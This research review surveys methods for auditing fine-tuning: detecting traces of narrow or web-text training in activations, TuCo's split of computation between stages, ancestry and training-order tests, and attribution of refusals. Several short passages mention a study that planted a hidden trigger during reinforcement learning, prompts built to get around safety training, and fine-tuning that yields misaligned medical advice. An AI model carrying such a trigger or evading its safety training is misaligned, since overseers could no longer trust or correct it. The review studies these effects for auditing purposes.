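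But the trace also became weaker. In the causal test, the push lost about half its effect on the tuning documents, and Diff Mining's signal faded as the share of web text grew. Neither experiment used more than two web pages per narrow document. A commercial training set might contain far less material on any one subject, and it is unknown at what point counting would fail too. For Llama 3.2 1B, even the result at 1:0.1 could mean either that the trace was gone or that ADL could no longer detect it.

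As the share of added web text increased, Kocher and colleagues also often saw pornographic and vulgar words rise in their lists. They suggest this may be because web pages contain slang and crude language, so training on them makes such words more likely. Earlier instruction training may also have suppressed these words, and further training on raw web text may have partly undone that. An auditor who noticed the pattern could suspect that a chat model had been further trained on web text, but the words would give little idea of which pages were used.

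## Continued training on web text alone

When a developer trains a finished base model on more web pages, the new text is mostly of a kind the model already predicts well. A constant bias towards any one subject would make most of those pages harder to predict. If the overfitting account is right, ADL should therefore find little, in contrast to what it finds after training on narrow data.

### Why the pushes should cancel

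At each position in a text, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Consider how the loss changes when the logit of one token, such as "cake", rises slightly. If "cake" does come next, the derivative is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave it. If anything else comes next, the derivative is p. When "cake" comes next in a fraction q of cases, the average is

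gradient = q(p − 1) + (1 − q)p = p − q

Training moves the logit against the gradient, so a negative gradient raises it and a gradient of zero leaves it alone.

Suppose the model gives "cake" a probability p of 0.001, but one token in 50 in the cake documents is "cake", so q is 0.02. The gradient on the logit for "cake" is p − q, or −0.019. It is about the same in every batch (the group of texts used for one training step), so the steps add up until p reaches 0.02. By then the logit has risen by about 3.0. Kocher and colleagues measured a similar average rise, 2.94, for "cake" in a real model.

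In ordinary web text q is also 0.001, so the average gradient is zero. Individual batches still deviate by chance. Among 10,000 tokens, "cake" should appear about ten times, give or take three, which gives a gradient with a typical size of

√(p(1 − p)/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The chance deviation is about a sixtieth of the narrow gradient, and its sign changes from batch to batch. Over 100 batches, the narrow gradients would add up to −1.9 if p barely moved, while the chance deviations would add up to only about 0.003 in either direction.

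A real model gives "cake" a different probability in every context, and adding the same vector to the residual stream everywhere affects all of these probabilities. The gradients on that vector cancel if the model's overestimates and underestimates balance across the training text, even if its individual predictions are wrong. Pre-training should already have corrected any constant imbalance, because it would raise the loss across many pages.

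The argument does not cover changes confined to particular contexts. A model may well learn a footballer's new club from a web page, but the effect would appear on text about that footballer and almost vanish in an average over 10,000 unrelated openings.

### Where the argument could fail

The calculation assumes that the model's predictions already match the new pages on average. This assumption is least likely to hold when training starts from a chat model, because chat tuning has moved its predictions away from raw web text. Further training on web pages would pull them back, and this might be detectable as a partial reversal of the chat tuning. The rise of vulgar words in Kocher and colleagues' mixed models may be an example.

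Web corpora also differ because their makers filter pages differently. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier that learned to distinguish the web corpora RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. The researchers then applied it to text written by language models, including one with 1.8 billion parameters that had trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Each model wrote 8,192 passages, and the classifier recognised the source corpus surprisingly well. The test slightly favours the classifier, because each passage began with a token drawn from the openings in the model's own training data. These models had also learned everything from one corpus, whereas continued training would only shift an existing model towards the new corpus.

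The gradient formula gives a rough size for such a shift. Suppose a filter for educational pages makes "students" 20% more common, so p is 0.001 and q is 0.0012. The gradient is −0.0002, which is smaller than the chance deviation in one batch. Over 100 batches it adds up to −0.02, well beyond the 0.003 expected from chance, so the model would learn the difference. But the logit would stop rising after about 0.18, compared with 3.0 for "cake". A shift that small might not put "students" in ADL's list of 20 tokens, though a method that counts small changes over many contexts would be more likely to detect it.

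Newer pages also contain new names. If a name's frequency rises from 1 to 20 tokens per million, its logit should eventually gain the same 3.0 as "cake", because the final rise depends on the ratio of q to p. But the gradient starts a thousand times smaller, so training may end long before the logit rises that far. The model can also learn to raise the name's probability only in relevant contexts, such as political news.

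Repetition has a stronger but more local effect. If the same page appears many times, the same word always follows a given opening, so q is 1 in that context. With p at 0.1, the gradient is −0.9, much larger in magnitude than the one for "cake" in the narrow documents. But this gradient arises only after that opening, so a memorised page may leave a strong signal on its own text and almost none on the random pages ADL uses.

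### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have applied ADL, a crosscoder, TuCo or a probe to a finished model whose only further training was on a general web corpus such as C4, FineWeb or OpenWebText. The claim that narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable signal while web-text fine-tuning does not is therefore an inference from the gradient argument, the experiments that mixed web text into narrow data, and the weak results for chat models.

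*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* comes close to testing continued training on web text alone. Its most diluted models trained on both false-fact documents and C4 pages, so training the same models on only the C4 pages would have been the control. A second run on a different random set of pages would make the result easier to interpret. Tokens found with ADL after both runs would reflect the corpus as a whole, a reversal of chat tuning, or the training process, while tokens found after only one run might reflect that particular set of pages.

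Such a control would also show how often a method reports a topic when there is none. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that "book" was a frequent false alarm, but their check cannot measure this rate because every model in it had a hidden word.

The study closest to a direct test is *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which applies crosscoders to checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, saved after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of pre-training. Some dictionary entries were shared by all the checkpoints and others were specific to one. By 286 billion tokens, entries that responded to single tokens or had no clear meaning had faded, while detectors for grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, had grown stronger.

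Training on a general corpus can leave differences that a crosscoder finds, which in this case concerned grammar rather than topics. But a model trained on only 1 billion tokens is still learning basic grammar, which a finished model has already learned. Comparing two late checkpoints would be closer to continued training on web text, and might reveal much less.

### How far the weights move

Continued pre-training can move a model's weights much further than supervised tuning does. The usual evidence comes from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which looked for redundancy in the weight changes from fine-tuning. Its method, DARE, sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it discards 90%, for example, it multiplies each remaining change by ten. Most changes from supervised tuning were smaller than 0.002, and discarding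 90% of all the changes usually did little harm. In a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model, even discarding 99% did little harm.

The method failed when the changes included a long period of continued pre-training. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a coding model made by supervised tuning of Code Llama, which is itself a version of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Yu and colleagues measured its weight changes from both ancestors:

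| Ancestor | Training since then | Range of the middle 80% of changes | Effect of discarding changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | Supervised tuning | −0.00018 to 0.00018 | Little harm, even at 90% |
| Llama 2 13B | 500 billion tokens of continued pre-training, then supervised tuning | −0.038 to 0.038 | At 10%, the score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to zero |

The size of the changes can explain the failure. Discarding a share d of the changes at random and enlarging the rest adds noise, with a variance proportional to

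d/(1 − d) × (size of the changes)²

The changes from Llama 2 are about 200 times as large as those from Code Llama. Discarding a tenth of the larger changes therefore adds more than 500 times as much variance as discarding nine tenths of the smaller ones.

The model in this case was trained on code rather than general web text, and on 500 billion tokens, far more than a typical supervised dataset contains. The case shows how much a very long run of next-token training can change a model, but not how much web text would change one in a run as short as ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, at the other extreme, leaves most stored weights unchanged.

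Large weight changes can contain little readable information. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes thousands of weights but leaves the model's output exactly the same. ADL depends on whether the changes act in the same direction on every text.

Suppose the change in one token's logit is the sum of 10,000 products, each a weight change multiplied by an input of +1 or −1. After narrow tuning, each weight change has a size of 0.0002, and training has matched its sign to an input that is the same on every text. Every product is then +0.0002, so the logit rises by 2 on every text. After long training on web text, each weight change has a size of 0.03, but the signs of the inputs vary from text to text. Most of the products cancel, so the logit rises or falls by about √10,000 × 0.03 = 3 on a single text. Averaged over 10,000 texts, the change shrinks to about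 0.03. This is nearly 70 times smaller than the average change after narrow tuning, even though each weight has moved 150 times as far.

In a real model, the changes on individual texts would not be random, because training shapes them to improve predictions. A method that examines each text separately might therefore still detect a signal.

### Restarting the learning rate

Some of the change from continued training has little to do with the data. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Developers usually raise it at the start of pre-training, then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak, which lets the model settle. If they later train the model on more text, they often raise the rate again, which researchers call re-warming.

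In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of re-warming, which means raising the learning rate again, by keeping the data the same. They took a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public corpus, then re-warmed it and trained it on the Pile again for 50 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out Pile text rose and later fell, but did not fully recover during the run.

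*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when training continued on the Pile, loss on held-out Pile text rose by up to 0.1, which means that the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by about 10%. With the same learning rates but new data from SlimPajama, a different corpus that is mostly web pages, loss rose by 0.35 and the probability fell by about 30%. Re-warming the learning rate alone therefore accounts for a noticeable part of the increase in loss. The larger increase with SlimPajama shows that two general corpora with similar sources can differ enough to affect a model.

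The gradient argument helps to explain the first result. The average gradient may still be close to zero, but a higher learning rate makes each chance deviation move the weights further, so the model drifts away from where it had settled. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that the model climbs out of a minimum in the loss and returns towards it as the rate falls. Their evidence is that prediction errors on the Pile and SlimPajama rose and fell together linearly when the model trained on the Pile, but not when it trained on SlimPajama.

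*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) fits an equation that predicts loss from the history of the learning rate. According to this equation, raising the rate more gradually makes the rise in loss smoother but hardly affects the final loss, which matches what Gupta and colleagues observed. How high the rate is raised matters more. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with SlimPajama, higher peaks improved predictions on the new corpus and worsened them on the old one.

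Developers can also continue training without re-warming the learning rate. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) describes how to extend a model's training from 8 trillion to 8.3 trillion tokens. Every schedule that included a warm-up lowered the model's test accuracy, and lowering the rate further from its final pre-training value of 0.000045 worked best. Two developers who continued training on the same pages with different schedules could therefore produce quite different models.

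An auditor who finds that a model has become slightly worse at predicting general text cannot conclude that it was trained on new kinds of data, because restarting training on the old data can have the same effect. A good version of the missing experiment would therefore compare the fine-tuned model with both the untouched original and a copy trained further on its old corpus. The copy would use the same learning rates as the fine-tuned model, so that the two differed only in the choice of pages.

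### Recognising a model's ancestry

Other research tests whether one model descends from another, often to settle ownership disputes. These tests must work even after someone has trained the copy further, so they rely on properties that survive continued training.

Many of them rely on the random weights from which every model starts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the similarity of two models with the similarity expected if they had started independently. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong resemblance by chance, which is valid whatever data the models trained on. A version that matches the models' activations could identify the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that developers had reused to build Llama 3.2 3B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses a simpler method that measures how widely the weights in each attention matrix vary and compares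 the pattern across layers.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tests whether new training data can confuse methods for identifying a model's base model. The researchers trained base models on OpenWebText from different random starting weights, then continued training them on either TinyStories (simple children's stories) or The Stack (computer code). Their method matched the resulting models to the right base model in both cases. Earlier methods had mostly tracked how similar the new corpus was to the old one, so code could mislead them. A good ancestry test is therefore unaffected by the new training data, which is what an auditor of fine-tuning data wants to identify.

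The probe text can also affect the result. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models through the tokens associated with their activations. On Chinese text, Qwen models resembled one another 6.2 times as strongly as they resembled Llama models, but on code most of that gap disappeared. A shared vocabulary alone can also make models look alike, so the researchers subtracted the similarity that remained when the two models read different texts. After this correction, every family with several members still had an average similarity above the 0.166 measured for unrelated models.

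Weights can also contain some information about how a model was trained. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) examined more than 110 pairs of open models. They separated independently trained models by how strength was distributed among the directions in the weight matrices. By comparing the alignment of the main directions, they made finer distinctions between models with the same base, including differences in the amount of training data and the type of post-training. This might help an auditor tell a long run of continued training from a short one, but it would not reveal what the web pages were about.

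### Recognising the order of the training data

The best evidence that ordinary training text leaves a detectable signal comes from its order. Models tend to remember recent training text slightly better than older text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this tendency to test whether a model comes from a particular training run. They take passages from the run's data and calculate

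ρ = rank correlation between log μ(xᵢ) and tᵢ

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to passage i, and tᵢ is the passage's position in the training order. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no correlation.

The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, too small to notice in individual passages. But with a million passages, chance typically produces correlations of only about 0.001, so even 0.01 is strong evidence. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six gave p-values of at most 10⁻⁸. They also found a probable error in the documentation of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model was supposed to have been trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its memory of the data correlated with the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

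More training on the same data did not erase this signal. In one OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on a further 544 billion tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰). It was also detectable in a later version after 2.3 trillion more tokens, although the evidence was weaker and the test needed four times as much text.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the order of their final training data. The developers of OLMo 2 had trained three copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and three of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy saw the same final 50 billion tokens, about 1% of pre-training, in a different order. The researchers generated 640 tokens of text with one copy, then measured how much more probable that text was under that copy than under the other two. The median p-value was 0.006 for the smaller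 model and 0.0014 for the larger one. The results varied widely because there were only two other copies to compare against, and a quarter of the trials with the larger model gave p-values above 0.06.

The three copies had seen exactly the same content, so there was no difference in topic for an auditor to find. Their text still differed enough to tell them apart in many trials. The copies were therefore distinguishable, but the differences between them did not reveal the subject of their training data.

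Detecting the signal requires a great deal of prior knowledge. The correlation test requires the original training passages in their original order, and the comparison of OLMo 2 copies requires those copies. A developer who has this material can confirm a suspicion that someone has used its model. An auditor who has only the models from before and after continued training cannot use either test to work out which pages the developer added.

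Activations may contain a similar signal. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, with five passes through the data in each, and recorded its activations on prompts about entities from each stage. The average activations for the six stages lay along a straight line, in the order of training. A direction calculated from only the last two stages also put the earlier ones in the right order. The researchers therefore suggested that someone who can fine-tune a model might be able to recover the order of its pre-training data. If this works for web text, an auditor could use activations to estimate how recently a model was trained on a particular subject, but would first need to choose the subjects to test.

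## Dividing one response between pre-training and fine-tuning

An auditor who finds a worrying answer may only need to know whether fine-tuning caused it, not what the tuning data was about. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) proposed Tuning Contribution, a measure of fine-tuning's share of the computation on one prompt. The method requires both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model, and takes about as much computation as running the prompt twice.

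### How TuCo splits the computation

TuCo runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt. At every layer, it also gives the incoming state to the matching layer of the pre-trained model. The pre-trained layer's output is the pre-training component (PTC), and whatever else the fine-tuned layer adds is the fine-tuning component (FTC):

PTCₗ = fₗ(xₗ)

FTCₗ = f′ₗ(xₗ) − fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the fine-tuned model's state as it enters layer l, fₗ is the pre-trained layer and f′ₗ the fine-tuned one. The two components add up to what the fine-tuned layer really produces, so the split is exact. Nuti and colleagues then sum each component over all the layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next, and take the ratio:

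TuCo = ‖Σ FTCₗ‖ / (‖Σ PTCₗ‖ + ‖Σ FTCₗ‖)

The bars stand for the size of a vector, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The paper illustrates this with a two-layer model whose state starts at zero. In the pre-trained version, the first layer outputs a vector h and the second outputs a copy of its input, so the final state is 2h. In the fine-tuned version, the first layer outputs 2h and the second outputs zero, so the final state is also 2h.

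| Layer | State coming in | Fine-tuned layer's output | Pre-training component | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2h | h | h |
| 2 | 2h | 0 | 2h | −2h |
| **Sum** | | 2h | 3h | −h |

TuCo is 1/(3 + 1), or 1/4. (These values match the paper's table, but the formulas beside it describe a fine-tuned model that ends at zero.) Comparing only the final states would suggest that fine-tuning had no effect, although it changed what both layers do. This is the main reason Nuti and colleagues give for measuring the whole computation.

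A small change to the example produces the opposite error. If the second fine-tuned layer outputs h instead of nothing, the fine-tuning components are h and −h, which cancel, so TuCo is 0. Yet the fine-tuned model now ends at 3h and the original at 2h. TuCo misses this difference because the second pre-trained layer receives 2h instead of h, and its larger output is counted as pre-training. In general, TuCo attributes to pre-training whatever the old layers output, even when fine-tuning has already altered their input.

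The paper's mathematical result does not exclude such cases. It limits how far apart the two final states can be:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ L M (1 + B)ᴸ β/(1 − β)

L is the number of layers, M is the largest output a pre-trained layer can produce, and B limits how much such a layer can magnify a difference in its input. The quantity β is the largest value of TuCo's ratio when it is calculated after each layer. In the modified example β is 1/2, because the components have not yet cancelled after the first layer. Nuti and colleagues used the final ratio for TuCo so that the shares of the two stages add up to 1. The limit containing the factor (1 + B)ᴸ is also very loose for a deep model, since with 32 layers and B equal to 1 that factor exceeds four billion.

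### Turning the fine-tuning component up and down

To test whether the fine-tuning component affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a constant α at every layer:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + PTCₗ + α FTCₗ

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model. They tried seven values from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine chat models with up to 13 billion parameters. One set of tests covered 23 views and traits, such as support for gun rights or a desire to be more creative, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. They used four fifths of the questions to choose the best α and the rest to measure its effect.

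Choosing α to increase agreement raised it by about 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing α to reduce agreement lowered it by 2.3 to 13.3 points, according to the averages in the paper's detailed results, but the main text gives reductions of up to 25.2 points. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, a suitable α improved accuracy in 71% of subjects, usually by a few points, though Gemma 7B's accuracy hardly changed.

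The component therefore influences the models' output, but that influence is harder to use as evidence about the tuning data. Agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24% in Llama 2 13B when α increased to 1.25, and Nuti and colleagues take this to mean that the fine-tuning data strongly represented such beliefs, though they did not examine the data. The web text used in pre-training also contains a great deal of Christian writing, so fine-tuning could have strengthened an existing tendency even if the tuning data contained few examples of it.

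### Web text and chats as prompts

If TuCo measures the influence of chat tuning, it should be higher on conversations than on ordinary web pages. Nuti and colleagues tested this on 97-token excerpts from 1,000 OpenWebText pages and on chats from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people rated an assistant's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

They report the result as an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen chat has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every chat scored higher than every excerpt. Eight models had AUCs between 0.89 and 1.0, and the other, Zephyr Gemma, had 0.63. They write that two models fell below 0.80, but their table shows only one.

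Zephyr Gemma's developers trained it on synthetic chats and preferences that emphasised helpfulness over harmlessness. The lack of safety data can explain at most part of a weak response to chats about harmful subjects, because Mistral and Vicuna had only instruction tuning and their values were 0.89 to 0.99.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every web excerpt scored 0.10 and every chat 0.11, the AUC would still be 1.0, so these results don't show how much more fine-tuning contributes to a chat than to a web excerpt.

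Formatting may also account for part of the difference. TuCo is computed only at the last token, and Nuti and colleagues do not report whether the web excerpts had the chat template. If they did not, each chat ended on a template token that had appeared throughout the model's tuning, while each excerpt was simply cut off after 97 tokens. The five models that normally received a long system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, all scored 0.99 or 1.0. The two Gemma-based models, which had no system prompt, scored 0.93 and 0.63. This pattern is consistent with an effect of formatting, but the models differ in many other ways. Putting both kinds of text in the same template would show whether formatting contributes to the difference.

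In a related set of experiments, TuCo was usually lower on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### What a model tuned on web text would score

OpenWebText served only as probe text in this experiment, and all nine models had been through chat or instruction tuning. The result means that chat tuning contributes less to processing a web page than to processing a chat, but it does not show that tuning on web pages would contribute little.

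A web-tuned model would almost certainly score above zero. The fine-tuning component is whatever the new layers do differently, so nearly any change in the weights produces one. According to the gradient argument, such changes cancel when averaged over many texts. But TuCo measures the component's size on each prompt before any averaging, so they cannot cancel in its score.

Suppose the summed fine-tuning components on three unrelated texts are (0.2, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.1). Their average is (0, 0), but their sizes are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the pre-training component has a size of 2.0 on each text, TuCo is about 0.13, 0.13 and 0.09. A long run of web training that moved the weights far might even produce a higher TuCo than chat tuning.

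TuCo can be above zero even without new behaviour. In the two-layer example, it is 1/4 although the final states are identical. To interpret a score of 0.13, an auditor would need to compare it with the score of a copy of the model trained further on its original corpus. Nuti and colleagues did not measure that baseline.

The size of a component is also a poor guide to its effect on the answer. Suppose the original model slightly prefers "Yes" to "No", with logits of 2.0 and 1.9. If fine-tuning adds 0.2 to the logit for "No", the preferred answer becomes "No", even though the fine-tuning component is small. A much larger component could leave the answer unchanged if it moved the activation in a direction that affects both logits equally.

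*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested which part of the activations carried a fine-tuned model's large improvement over its base model. Copying one set of coordinates from the fine-tuned model, chosen for their geometric structure, raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the activations along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so nearly all of the improvement depended on a very small part of the space. TuCo adds all the dimensions together, so it cannot separate that part from the rest.

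### Responses that both stages can produce

Even a perfect measurement of the computation would leave open how to define fine-tuning's share of a response, because the base model may already be able to give that response. For example, base models refuse some harmful requests without any chat tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and the corresponding chat models on 100 harmful instructions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

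They also looked for a shared mechanism. For each model they calculated a refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Adding a chat model's direction to its base model's activations made the base model refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction from the base model almost eliminated its refusals. Chat tuning had apparently strengthened a mechanism these two base models already used.

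The results for LLaMA 1 7B were less clear. Its base model refused about half of the requests, but removing the direction did not stop the refusals, many of which were claims that it did not understand or did not know how. The researchers included this model because its web text predates the release of ChatGPT, whose refusals may appear in newer corpora. They leave open whether this explains the difference, since LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model.

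How often a base model refuses depends heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up test, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When an introduction described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them, although many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. A polite assistant in a text is likely to turn down a harmful request, so a base model will often continue the text that way.

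In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in newer base models. On another set of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B refused 48%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. They then searched each model for a small group of neurons that could produce refusals by itself. They froze the weights and trained on-off switches, rewarding refusals from the selected neurons and harmful answers from the rest. Each group made up less than 1% of the model but refused every request on its own. Without the group, the models almost never refused.

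Using examples of refusals to select neurons is itself a kind of training, so the selected neurons may produce refusals to every request partly because the search assembled a refusing model from useful pieces. Removing random neurons did much less damage, but the random groups had not been through the same search. The refusals from the untouched base models are more direct evidence of what the models learned in pre-training.

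The neurons would in any case be hard to use for attribution. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same checkpoint, the groups of neurons they found overlapped by only 26% on average. The group they tracked across checkpoints also changed gradually during safety tuning. A model can evidently refuse by several routes, so finding that fine-tuning changed one of them does not prove that the model needed that change to refuse.

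Instruction-following raises the same difficulty. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned models on responses without the corresponding instructions. The models still learned to follow instructions and to reject unsafe requests. Fine-tuning had shown them what an answer looks like, but they must have learned how to match an answer to a request largely during pre-training.

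Developers are blurring the boundary between pre-training and fine-tuning. A reader of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen2's pre-training data included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to pre-training. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time against two models trained with such reflections. If one of these two models later refuses a request, an auditor who assumes that refusal comes from chat fine-tuning will attribute it to the wrong stage.

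### Asking what would have happened without a stage

A more direct definition of attribution is counterfactual: a stage contributed to a response if the model would have behaved differently without it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage S as

effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

where θ is the set of weights at the end of training and γ measures the behaviour on input x, for example the log probability of an answer. The second term refers to a model trained in the same way except that the updates in stage S never happened.

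The effects of removing each stage need not add up to the model's whole response. Kissane and colleagues reported average refusal rates of 48% before chat tuning and 90% after it. If a model with chat tuning but no pre-training could not refuse at all, removing fine-tuning would lower the rate by 42 points and removing pre-training would lower it by 90. These effects sum to 132 points, more than the 90% refusal rate, because refusals that need both stages are counted twice.

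Averaging each stage's contribution over the two possible orders makes the parts add up to the total. Fine-tuning contributes 0 points if it comes first and 42 if it comes second, an average of 21. Pre-training contributes 48 points if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, an average of 69. The averages sum to 90, but weighting the two orders equally is a convention, as is TuCo's division by size. No experiment can show which convention is correct. The claim that fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 48% to 90% doesn't depend on either convention.

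For the last stage, an outside auditor with both models already has the counterfactual, since the original model is what would have existed without the tuning. Running the same prompt through it gives

log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

the change in the log probability of the response y. This says nothing about the mechanism, but it measures the effect on the response itself. Its weakness is the choice of prompt, as the Pythia results show. A base model may look incapable of a response only because it does not recognise the chat template, so the auditor should try several formats before crediting the response to fine-tuning.

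The effect of an earlier stage is harder to measure, because a model trained without that stage usually does not exist. Zhang and colleagues estimate its behaviour without retraining. They record the gradients and other details of every training step, then use derivatives to calculate how skipping a step would have affected the later ones. To check the estimates, they retrained models with a stage left out. For a Gemma model that classified toxic comments, the correlations between estimated and actual effects were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for its three stages. For a model that classified photographs of faces, they ranged from 0.55 to 0.84.

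Zhang and colleagues' limit on the error can grow exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage being studied, so the method suits fine-tuning better than early pre-training. The method also requires records that normally only the developer has. They say its use on large models remains an open question.

Attributing behaviour to single training examples also has problems. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a hidden trigger in a model during reinforcement learning and tested whether standard methods could identify the responsible training samples. Once the model had fully learned the behaviour, a sample's fluency could serve as a proxy for whether it contained the behaviour. A method could therefore appear to identify the responsible samples when it had only identified fluent ones.

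*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think and measured how much each part of a prompt influenced the model's mistakes. Supervised tuning changed these influences most, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed them less. But the test followed mistakes the model made early in supervised tuning, so supervised tuning could correct them before reinforcement learning began.

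### Moving parts between the two models

Other methods swap parts of the fine-tuned model into the original and test whether the fine-tuned behaviour appears. Chaudhury did this with the activations of one layer at a time and measured the effect on the model's tendency to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

Swapping activations can mislead researchers about where training changed the model, because a layer may only pass on a signal from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced the weights of one attention head or neuron in the base model with the fine-tuned ones, kept the prompt the same, and measured how much this restored an internal signal for following instructions. The likely sources of the signal were in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered it and passed it on. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) also varies the tokens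 at which the fine-tuned weights apply, so researchers can search for the smallest combination of weights and tokens that reproduces the fine-tuned output.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, asked whether fine-tuning changes how a model reads a prompt or how it writes the answer. As a model reads, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token, which it consults when it writes later tokens. Loos and Eberle let the original model write while consulting the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, and the reverse. They tested 12 narrowly trained behaviours in three models that already had instruction tuning:

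| | The fine-tuned model relies on its stored vectors | It does not rely on them |
|---|---|---|
| **The vectors are enough for the original model** | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, most harmful advice and flattery | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **They are not enough** | Harmful advice in Qwen, when the last prompt token is left out | Extracting data as JSON, converting spelling to pronunciation |

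In Qwen2.5, for example, a model tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model never did. The original gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's stored vectors throughout. Loos and Eberle suggest that for such behaviours, fine-tuning works like a learned instruction that activates something the original model can already express. Skills such as producing JSON depended mostly on the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing. Fine-tuned models relied less on their stored vectors with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, so the table's results may not hold for other training recipes.

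The result suggests that TuCo could underestimate the effect of fine-tuning on habits such as answering in German. Much of that change was in the model's representations of the system prompt and chat template tokens, before the answer began. TuCo passes these altered representations through the pre-trained layers and counts what those layers carry to the last token as pre-training. The more a behaviour depends on this process, the smaller its fine-tuning component may look. No published study appears to have tested this by applying TuCo and cache patching to the same models, or to have repeated the original TuCo experiments.
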